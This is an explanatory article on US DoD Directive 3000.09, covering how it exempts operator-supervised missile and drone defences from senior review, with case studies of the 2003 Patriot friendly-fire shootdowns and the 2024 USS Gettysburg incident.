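# How US DoD Directive 3000.09 treats autonomous defence against missiles and drones

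## What is Directive 3000.09, and why does it single out defence against missiles and drones?

Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Defense Department's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a rewritten version in January 2023. Both versions generally require three top Pentagon officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Some defensive weapons are exempt, including guns and missiles that shoot down anything flying at a ship or base while an operator watches.

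A DoD directive sets policy for the department and assigns jobs to its officials. The department can change Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress, but the law requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), applies to the secretary's office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and every other body inside the department. It does not bind the CIA, which is a separate agency, or other countries' armed forces. It also does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

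Interest in military robots had been growing for some years before 2012. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, begins its account with the Pentagon's long-range drone plans of 2005 and 2007. Those plans were mostly about surveillance and sparing crews dull, dirty or dangerous work, but the technology soon raised the question of which actions a military should hand to a machine. In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, urged the department to use autonomy more aggressively, according to an account the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gave in the week after the directive came out. A working group inside the department wrote the policy after studying how the department had used autonomy and how it might use it in future, according to *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*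 (2018), a US paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons.

The stated aim of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Jamming, a coding error or a confused operator could each cause one. Shooting down a friendly aircraft would be an example. The United States paper gives another, attacking an authorised target after the two sides have negotiated a ceasefire.

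### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. An *operator-supervised* weapon ("human-supervised" in the 2012 text) is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can intervene and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

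Most public discussion instead describes a person as in, on or out of "the loop". *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) applies those terms to target selection, and they roughly match the directive's classes.

| Class | Loop term | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | Selects the target or specific target group | Homing missile fired at aircraft the pilot has chosen |
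| Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | Monitors, and can halt the weapon | Ship's gun in automatic mode |
| Other autonomous | Out of the loop | Activates the weapon, then cannot intervene | Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles in search of enemy radars |

A weapon's class depends on whether an operator selects its targets, not on how technically sophisticated it is. A missile system can find and track targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact, and still count as semi-autonomous. Harpy, though decades old, counts as autonomous because no operator selects the particular radar it hits.

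The hard cases depend on the meaning of "specific target group". The 2023 text defines it as a discrete set, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, and excludes a general class or type, such as a model of aircraft. In air defence, an operator who selects one incoming formation has therefore selected every aircraft in it, whereas an instruction to shoot any drone of a given model leaves the selection to the machine. The definition doesn't make clear, however, whether a drone swarm sent against a tank formation may hunt for the individual tanks if the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written after the White House ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, gives this example.

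By definition, a supervising operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but Scharre and Horowitz concede that in a very short engagement the operator may be too late to stop a wrong shot and able only to prevent the next one.

### No ban, and no person required for each shot

Mistakes about the directive have persisted, even among officers whose work depended on it. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said existing policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, said something similar about lethal force against people. Gregory Allen corrected both in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The directive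 contains no such requirement. Allen found the colonel's error especially striking because the directive expressly exempted defence against drones from the extra review.

The directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon. A weapon outside the exemptions faces an additional review, which it can pass. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), the former head of the Pentagon office that produced the 2023 text, recalls that advocacy groups suspected the department of stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside it believed such weapons were forbidden. The US does promise a "human in the loop" for nuclear weapons, but that commitment comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

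The directive requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not define "appropriate". The United States defended this omission in its 2018 paper by arguing that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, since computers perform some functions better than people do.

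The same paper separates judgment from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button each time the system recommends a shot has full control of the weapon but exercises almost no judgment. Automation can free an operator from routine tasks, leaving more time to understand the situation. As Horowitz describes it, the judgment for Phalanx, a ship's gun, comes early, when a commander authorises its use to protect the ship and an operator decides when to switch it to automatic.

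This is a reasonable account of how such weapons work, but as a standard it is hard to fail. Deveraux accepts the emphasis on judgment and even argues that a person is always in the loop somewhere, because people design the weapon, assign its mission and choose when to use it. He objects that the directive covers the development of autonomous weapons at length but gives little guidance on when a commander should turn one on.

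### The weapons that came first

By 2012 the US military had been using defensive weapons with automatic modes for about three decades, so the working group wrote its rules to account for equipment already in service.

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. The Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on the gun, it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at a target, then assess whether it has destroyed it, all without human help. Against missiles, it fires 4,500 rounds a minute, which empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. Horowitz writes that a person normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can track and engage.

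The Army uses the same gun on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, a role known as C-RAM, and sent it to Iraq in the mid-2000s. *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations on the newer version that let operators track and identify a target by eye before the gun fires.

Aegis is a larger system that links a warship's radars and computers to its missiles. It went to sea in 1983 on the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. Crews can run it in modes with different degrees of autonomy, as Scharre (2023) notes in his annotated copy of the 2023 directive in *NOTEWORTHY*. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive.

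Patriot, the Army's land-based missile system, entered service in January 1984, and its two modes show the difference between "in" and "on" the loop. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* that early guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army had taken the logic for that mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was far less other traffic to confuse with a target. Crews first used automatic mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud missiles that left too little time for a person to work through each engagement.

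Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had fielded or were developing supervised defensive systems of this general type.

### How much time there is

The case for automatic defence rests largely on arithmetic. The curve of the Earth hides a missile skimming the sea until it is quite close. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is roughly

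4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height).

A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water from about 28 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes 31 seconds. The crew has at most that long, even if the radar detects the missile the instant it clears the horizon. In that time, they have to work out what the object is and whether it is hostile, and an interceptor has to fly out to meet it. A gun with a range of 2 km has under seven seconds to stop the slower missile and just over two to stop the faster one.

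One person could perhaps approve one shot in 92 seconds. The other difficulty is the number of targets. If 20 drones arrive within 60 seconds and each needs a 10-second decision, the decisions take 200 seconds in total. A single operator could decide on only six drones in that minute. Four operators could keep pace if they divided the targets perfectly.

The drone example depends more on its assumptions than the missile example does. Many drones are slow, and at 50 metres per second they would take more than nine minutes to cover the same 28 km, so the defenders would run short of time only if they detected or identified the drones late. An operator might also select the whole formation with one decision, which could keep the weapon semi-autonomous. The argument for using an automatic mode against drones is therefore strongest when they are detected or identified late and come in large numbers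 from several directions at once.

### Why defence got separate treatment

These weapons also had features that made them easier to accept. Scharre and Horowitz noted that the weapons targeted objects rather than people, protected occupied bases and vehicles, and had supervisors on site who could physically shut them down. According to Horowitz, the administrative reason for the exemption was that the department's ordinary reviews were already enough to ensure that such systems were safe to develop and use.

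Patriot's record makes that last judgment look a little generous. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18. According to Hawley, after the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire without a second check. Interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the radar. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit the F-18.

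The United States paper concludes that such failures often come from operator error, and that better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent them. Hawley, who led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance afterwards, also wanted more training but was much less hopeful about it. He wrote that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and that people are very bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then overruling it within seconds. His account seems more convincing, since he had warned of the problem in an unpublished paper in 1992. By his account, a weapon designed to be supervised by an operator can be close to fully automatic when its crew is poorly prepared. By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training but had not made the training much longer.

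## Which defensive weapons may select and engage targets without senior review?

The 2023 text exempts two groups of defensive weapons from senior review, the extra approval by three top officials. Paragraph 1.2.d.(2) covers weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them, and paragraph 1.2.d.(3) covers those that defend drones and other uncrewed craft. Both exemptions depend on how the department intends to use a weapon, so the same gun can be exempt in one role and need review in another.

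### Defending people: paragraph 1.2.d.(2)

A weapon has to meet five conditions to qualify under this paragraph.

To be exempt from senior review, a defensive weapon must be operator-supervised. The Department of Defense defines this as being designed so that operators can intervene before "unacceptable" damage occurs, even if the weapon has failed. The definition doesn't specify how many weapons one person may watch, where that person sits or how many seconds they need to intervene. It also doesn't define "unacceptable", so it is unclear whether a weapon qualifies if its operator can stop a second mistaken shot but not the first.

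The targets must be materiel, the military's word for equipment. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, gives aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles as examples and says the wording rules out people. Crewed aircraft probably still count as materiel. Scharre's list doesn't distinguish them from drones, and the same paragraph of the directive uses "with onboard personnel" when it means only platforms that carry people. On this reading, an attacking bomber is a materiel target even though the shot will probably kill its crew.

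The wording favours the broader reading, and so does the history of the equipment. The Army first intended Patriot for use against conventional aircraft (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). The argument for the narrower reading is that, if people accepted these weapons partly because they shoot at objects rather than people, it seems odd to let a machine choose to shoot down a jet with two people aboard without the extra review.

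The weapon must also be for "local defense", and its purpose must be to intercept an attack. The directive allows networked defence, in which the weapon protects a base or ship from somewhere else, so "local" presumably describes what the weapon protects and not where it stands. The directive gives no distance at which defending one base becomes defending a whole region.

The attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack. A lone missile seconds away from a ship is time-critical. A large formation of slow drones could be a saturation attack even if the defenders have watched it approach for several minutes. A single slow drone, spotted early, seems to be neither. The directive doesn't define either term. It also doesn't specify whether a crew must wait until such an attack has begun before switching to automatic mode, or may leave that mode on for weeks in case one comes.

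The last condition is that there are people at the base or aboard the platform. The text sets no minimum number, so one caretaker would seem to be enough. It is less clear whether a base that people visit only for maintenance would qualify.

### Defending uncrewed craft: paragraph 1.2.d.(3)

This paragraph of the directive keeps the conditions on supervision and materiel targets but omits most of the others. The uncrewed craft being defended must be "operationally deployed", though the defence need not be local and the attack need not be fast or large. Scharre called the omission interesting and pointed out that the department could now put a supervised system such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without any special approval.

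Read literally, the directive allows a missile launcher guarding an uncrewed boat to select and fire on a slow vessel still half an hour away, without senior review. The same launcher guarding a destroyer would need that review before anyone fielded it for that purpose. This seems the wrong way round, because protecting equipment is a weaker reason than protecting a crew to risk mistakenly firing on a fishing boat. The word "defending" sets a loose limit, since an unprovoked attack on a distant ship isn't defence. The directive doesn't explain why it treats the two cases differently.

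### Seven cases

The directive includes a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review. It asks whether:

- an earlier senior review already covers the weapon, or the department intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon
- it is an operator-supervised weapon against equipment that defends crewed platforms or installations from time-critical or saturation attacks
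- it is an operator-supervised weapon against equipment that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment

A weapon needs only one "yes" on the chart to go through the ordinary acquisition process. The chart omits the phrases "local defense" and "operationally deployed", which appear in the paragraphs it illustrates. Since the chart is only an aid, the paragraphs should presumably prevail where the two differ.

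The table assumes that each weapon can select its own targets and that no earlier senior review covers it.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyer's gun in automatic mode, firing at incoming missiles | No | It meets all five conditions |
| Launcher several kilometres from the staffed base it protects | No, if an operator supervises it and the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | The text allows networked defence |
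| Gun guarding a deployed uncrewed vessel | No, if an operator supervises it and it fires only at equipment | Paragraph 1.2.d.(3) applies, even without time pressure |
| Missiles defending an unstaffed depot | Yes | The depot has no personnel and is not a vehicle or vessel |
| Base gun that fires at approaching people | Yes | People are not materiel |
| Interceptors sent to hunt distant launch crews | Yes | The crews are people, and hunting them is not local defence |
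| Base system whose operator has lost the link | Unclear | It depends on what the system does without the link |

Some of these answers would change with a different weapon or target. A jammer that only disrupts a drone's electronics could defend the empty depot without senior review, because a separate exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. That exemption doesn't require an operator to supervise. The base gun could be exempt from review if it fired at a truck speeding towards the gate, because the truck counts as equipment even though its driver does not.

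If the interceptors attack the launch vehicles and not their crews, the targets are materiel, and the need for senior review depends on whether the attack counts as "local defense". An official who relied on the flow chart alone might conclude that destroying a launcher 100 km away defends the base against a saturation attack. The paragraph makes that conclusion much harder to justify. If the launchers threatened an uncrewed vessel, however, the "local defense" condition would not apply.

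The hardest case is a weapon that loses its communications link to its operators. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators can intervene even after a failure, and the glossary lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. These definitions suggest that a weapon doesn't qualify as operator-supervised if it keeps choosing targets after losing its only link. A weapon that stops firing when the link drops, or that someone on site can shut down, probably does qualify. But the directive never says this directly, and a designer could argue that a weapon built with a reliable link is still "designed" for supervision even after the link fails.

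In networked defence, it is less clear what counts as the weapon. Bondar and Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that software which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike should itself count as an autonomous weapon. If so, officials would have to test the command software against the exemption as well as each launcher, which would be awkward if the same software both defended a base and directed attacks. A service that is unsure can ask the directive's working group for advice, though DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* reports that the group doesn't make the decision.

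### Approving a group instead of each target

A weapon also avoids senior review if it is semi-autonomous, meaning that an operator selects the targets, individually or as a specific group. This exemption has no defensive conditions, so the targets need not be materiel, the attack need not be urgent and nobody has to be living on the base. It applies only if the department intends none of the weapon's modes to work autonomously, so a system like Patriot can't use it for its automatic mode just because it also has a semi-automatic one.

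In air defence, selecting a group of targets saves time because one decision can cover a whole formation. A swarm may or may not count as a "specific target group", but twenty drones flying together on one bearing are much like the directive's own example, a particular flight of aircraft. The operator also need not know exactly which drone each interceptor will hit. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes homing munitions that lock on after launch, as long as the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only targets the operator has selected.

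An operator who orders a system to shoot "everything that enters this area in the next ten minutes" doesn't know what will enter, so has selected a place and a period instead of a discrete group. A sensible test, which the directive doesn't provide, is whether the operator could have pointed to every member of the group when approving it. A drone that joins from another direction 30 seconds later would fail that test and need a new decision. Half the swarm might also need one if it broke away and the system lost track of which drones the operator had approved. The directive doesn't say how long an approval lasts.

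Scharre considers the definition of a specific target group the most important clarification in the 2023 text, because the term had caused much confusion. The definition helps in obvious cases, but approving a group involves little judgment if the operator has only the computer's classification of all 20 objects as hostile to go on. A friendly aircraft wrongly included in the group would be approved along with the rest.

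### Patriot in 2003

The two Patriot shootdowns in the invasion of Iraq tested what a supervisor can do when the computer has misidentified a target.

On the night of 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew's equipment sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

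The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that its crew did not know about. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the Patriot crew had waited, but the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

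US Central Command's inquiry attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", within their rules and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings explain more, because a failed transponder accounts for the missing reply but not for why the computer classified a descending jet as a missile.

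According to the British summary, the crew launched the interceptor, so people apparently made this decision. They had a false label on a screen and very little to check it against.

In the second shootdown, an automatic shot at a false missile track hit an F/A-18 and killed its US Navy pilot, Nathan White. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation traced the incident to operators at two Patriot batteries. The military's report took more than 20 months to come out.

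The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready", saying he had enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch. Hawley called this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. The dispute matters for the exemption because Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight. The officer therefore nominally had the power to intervene that the directive's definition requires, but the aircraft was still lost.

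The same weapon did very well against its intended targets. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at defended areas. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

In the 2003 Iraq war, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft, or 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. With thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, a computer that very rarely misclassifies friendly aircraft can still produce a large share of wrong shots. The Defense Science Board concluded that the "largely automatic" way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for that war, and it wanted operators to have more control.

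### A human decision in the Red Sea

Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind another. The ship's team had mistaken the jets for Houthi anti-ship missiles, like those the strike group had been facing that night.

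The Navy's investigation of the USS Gettysburg shootdown blamed a human decision. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, investigators found that the captain was wrong to shoot, given all the information available to him. He had lost track of the situation, they found, and his team could not help him recover it. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, but the people on watch didn't know it was failing that night. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier in the evening. The cruiser had operated with the rest of its group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

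Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The U.S. Navy's summary mentions a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning the captain's team did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

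Requiring a person to decide would not have prevented this. An automatic mode would not necessarily have done better, because it would have used the same faulty identification data. The Defense Science Board had named poor identification and a poor shared picture of the airspace as two of the main failures of 2003, and both recurred in 2024.

### Does supervision work at these speeds?

The exemption's conditions on urgency and human supervision are in tension. The less time an attack allows, the more clearly it is time-critical, but the less a supervisor can do about a mistake. A gun with two seconds to stop a fast missile easily meets the urgency condition, but supervision of that shot is almost nominal.

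Hawley's research gives the best evidence against relying on supervision. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Patriot's automatic mode made the job harder because it gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Tests before the war had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. The Army's board called Patriot "too lethal" for people with such limited training.

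Even so, Hawley supports highly automated defence in some circumstances. He expects operators who approve every shot to be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and he warns that supervisors who distrust the machine can also interfere too much. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the engagement. Ballistic missiles often left too little time to get approval. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky Iraq had no more missiles for it to stop.

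The case for supervised automatic fire is therefore strong when missiles arrive faster than people can deal with them and few friendly aircraft are nearby. Supervisors are a poor safeguard against a first mistake. They are most useful before the shooting, when they decide whether to turn on automatic mode, and after a first mistake, when they can turn it off.

A gun on a ship in empty ocean and a missile battery beneath a busy air route can qualify for the exemption on the same terms. None of its conditions concerns how many friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby, although crowded airspace did much to make Patriot dangerous in 2003. Commanders have to manage the difference in risk, for instance by setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended after the shootdowns.

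## What checks does an exempt weapon still face, and what does senior review add?

An exempt weapon skips senior review, but most of the directive still applies to it. The military service that builds an exempt weapon still has to test it, train its operators, have lawyers review it and record why the exemption applies. In senior review, officials from outside the service check many of the same subjects.

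### What still binds an exempt weapon

The general standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to exempt weapons too. Because that standard is vague, the specific rules about controls probably matter more in practice. The 2023 directive requires an interface that shows which actions the system will perform and which the operator must. The interface must also report the system's status, so a crew can tell whether its gun is in automatic mode, and give trained operators clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

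The weapon must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. For a counter-drone gun, that could mean decoys, jamming and drones that suddenly scatter. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and check that the weapon can withstand cyberattacks. If it uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. A 2026 memo is meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026), but under the directive's 2023 text, a service must still test a weapon even if it buys it faster.

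The tests are supposed to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works and rarely fails. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It gives no figure, so although Patriot's error rate in 2003 was clearly too high, an engineer couldn't learn from the directive what rate would have been acceptable.

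Testing must also show that the weapon finishes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from an operator. It is unclear whether a networked weapon may keep firing after it loses its link. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, read the 2023 exemption as allowing this. That reading seems too generous, because a weapon that needs an operator's input to continue can't get it over a dead link and would have to stop. But the rule constrains the weapon less if it is still within its original time and area limits when the link fails.

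After the first operational tests, the service must test later changes to the weapon to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features. It must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. Moving a missile battery from an empty desert to a site beneath a busy air route looks like such a change, although the directive doesn't give that example.

Each service must have lawyers review any autonomous weapon it intends to buy or modify for compliance with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The service must also certify that operators have had suitable training, and make sure that they and their commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy. The Patriot crews' training in 2003 would have failed this requirement. But the requirement doesn't guarantee better training. The directive's 2012 version had a very similar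 rule, yet Hawley found in 2017 that Patriot training was little longer than before.

The service also has to justify its use of the exemption in writing. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees how the Pentagon buys and maintains weapons, must make sure the Pentagon's purchasing rules require this record. The service should write it before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not require anyone to publish the record or send it to Congress.

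Finally, combatant commanders, who run US military operations in each region, need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. A commander would need it, for example, to set a base's anti-missile gun to fire at approaching soldiers. The rule restricts commanders less where an exemption is loosely worded. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in the paragraph on uncrewed craft. He imagined a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon that wandered near enemy tanks and fought them in its own defence. A commander who sent it there to start that fight would be stretching the exemption, but this might be hard to prove.

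### Who approves the other weapons

A weapon that isn't exempt has to pass senior review twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. All three officials must approve the weapon each time.

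For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a weapon it intends to produce. For smaller programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review. Laboratory work and field experiments come earlier, and Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the directive's reviews don't cover them. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, so a service can't avoid the second review by calling the weapon a prototype.

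The table compares what the services must do for an exempt weapon with what the senior officials must verify for any other autonomous weapon.

| Subject | Exempt weapon | Review before formal development | Review before fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Service designs for it | Design allows it | Service has demonstrated it |
| Time and area limits | Service tests them | Design respects them | No separate item |
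| Risks to non-targets | No separate item | Design and planned use account for them | No separate item |
| Safety and cybersecurity | Service builds them in | Design includes them | Protections and monitoring are in place |
| Testing | Service carries it out | Plans exist | Tests were realistic and showed the system can be reprogrammed quickly |
| Training and controls | Service provides them | No separate item | Both are adequate |
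| AI principles, if it uses AI | Service follows them | Plans exist to follow them | Use will follow them |
| Legal review | Service ensures one takes place | Preliminary review is complete | Full review is complete |

Most subjects appear in both lists, so the exemption mainly removes an outside check on whether the service has done its work. Losing that check may matter little for a gun with a record as long as Phalanx's. It matters more for a weapon with little history, because the people who want to field it are largely judging their own evidence.

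The most important substantive difference is in the row on non-targets. Senior officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects it isn't meant to hit, which in air defence include friendly jets and airliners. The law of war and the rules against unintended engagements still protect them when a weapon is exempt, but no one has to make this specific check before development. Given what happened to the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003, the check would be useful for exempt weapons too.

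Under senior review, the Pentagon's general counsel also coordinates with the service on both legal reviews. For an exempt weapon, the general counsel provides guidance on significant legal issues, but the directive doesn't require this coordination on each review.

Exempt weapons still face some outside scrutiny. The director of operational test and evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, approves operational test plans for major programmes and others that office oversees, exempt or not. This check may be weakening. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" department-wide efforts to test and evaluate major weapons.

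### The working group

The 2023 text created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to help the senior officials with their reviews. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair. Its members represent the acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices, along with several parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving members of the military.

Scharre told Breaking Defense that the 2012 text had required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to contact. A service now sends its request to the policy office, and can first ask the working group whether a weapon needs review and what problems the officials are likely to raise. Kallenborn thought the group seemed useful because the questions are technical and highly context-specific, but said much would depend on who sat on it.

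The working group gives this advice only when a service asks. If a service wrongly decides that its weapon is exempt, the directive has no routine step that would bring the mistake to the group's attention. In its 2023 assessment, Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, asked for more clarity about who decides whether a weapon needs review.

### When a modified weapon must come back

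A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if changes take it outside what the officials approved. This means substantial changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face. Fixing a minor software bug wouldn't normally require a new review, but adapting a weapon to attack trucks when it was approved for use against ships would.

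A weapon's exemption from senior review depends on its use. Suppose the Navy replaced the software that picks targets for a ship's gun with a newly trained AI model. The gun would still be exempt if it defended a crewed ship against missiles under an operator's supervision. The Navy would have to test the new software and ensure a legal review of the modification, but the three senior officials would not review it. If a weapon had needed senior review, a similar change could require them to review it again. This gives the services an incentive to try new targeting software on defensive weapons first, which could be sensible if they test it well, because these weapons at least have supervisors.

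### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2023 text, any one of the four officials involved in the two reviews can request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers.

Under the 2012 text, a waiver couldn't remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits this exception, but the Pentagon probably still can't field a weapon that no lawyer has examined. The waiver covers only the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires it, while the services' duty to ensure legal reviews appears elsewhere. A waiver could remove the senior officials' check that a legal review had taken place, and perhaps the general counsel's part in it, but the service would still need the review itself. Restoring the old exception would settle the matter.

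A waiver also leaves the duties on testing, training and controls in place. A weapon with a waiver therefore faces roughly the same checks as an exempt one, without having to meet the exemption's conditions. It need not be defensive or have a supervisor, and it could target people.

Human Rights Watch calls the waivers "significant loopholes" and wants the Pentagon to limit their use. It accepts that an exception for defence against equipment may be legitimate, but objects that the Pentagon could allow an autonomous weapon to target people and waive even the review. An unnamed Pentagon official took campaigners' questions at a briefing on 30 January 2023, but the reported answers dealt with changes in wording and the record of reviews, not this objection. A new threat can appear faster than a review can finish, which justifies having a waiver but is a weaker argument for not limiting how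 long it lasts.

### What the public knows about reviews

In 2019, more than six years after the review became Pentagon policy, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The site noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that the deputy secretary had granted waivers.

The department has since said less. When campaigners asked about past reviews at the January 2023 briefing, the official said the department was "constantly having conversations" about how weapons fell under the directive, but he couldn't discuss individual ones. That November, a Pentagon spokeswoman wouldn't say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, as Bajak reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) described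 officials as "tight-lipped" about which systems had been reviewed and with what result.

Through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress also requires the secretary of defense to report every year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including a list of systems. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, and the Congressional Research Service gives the end of 2029 as the final deadline. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the reports can be unclassified with a classified annex. In March 2026, almost three months after the first deadline, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them.

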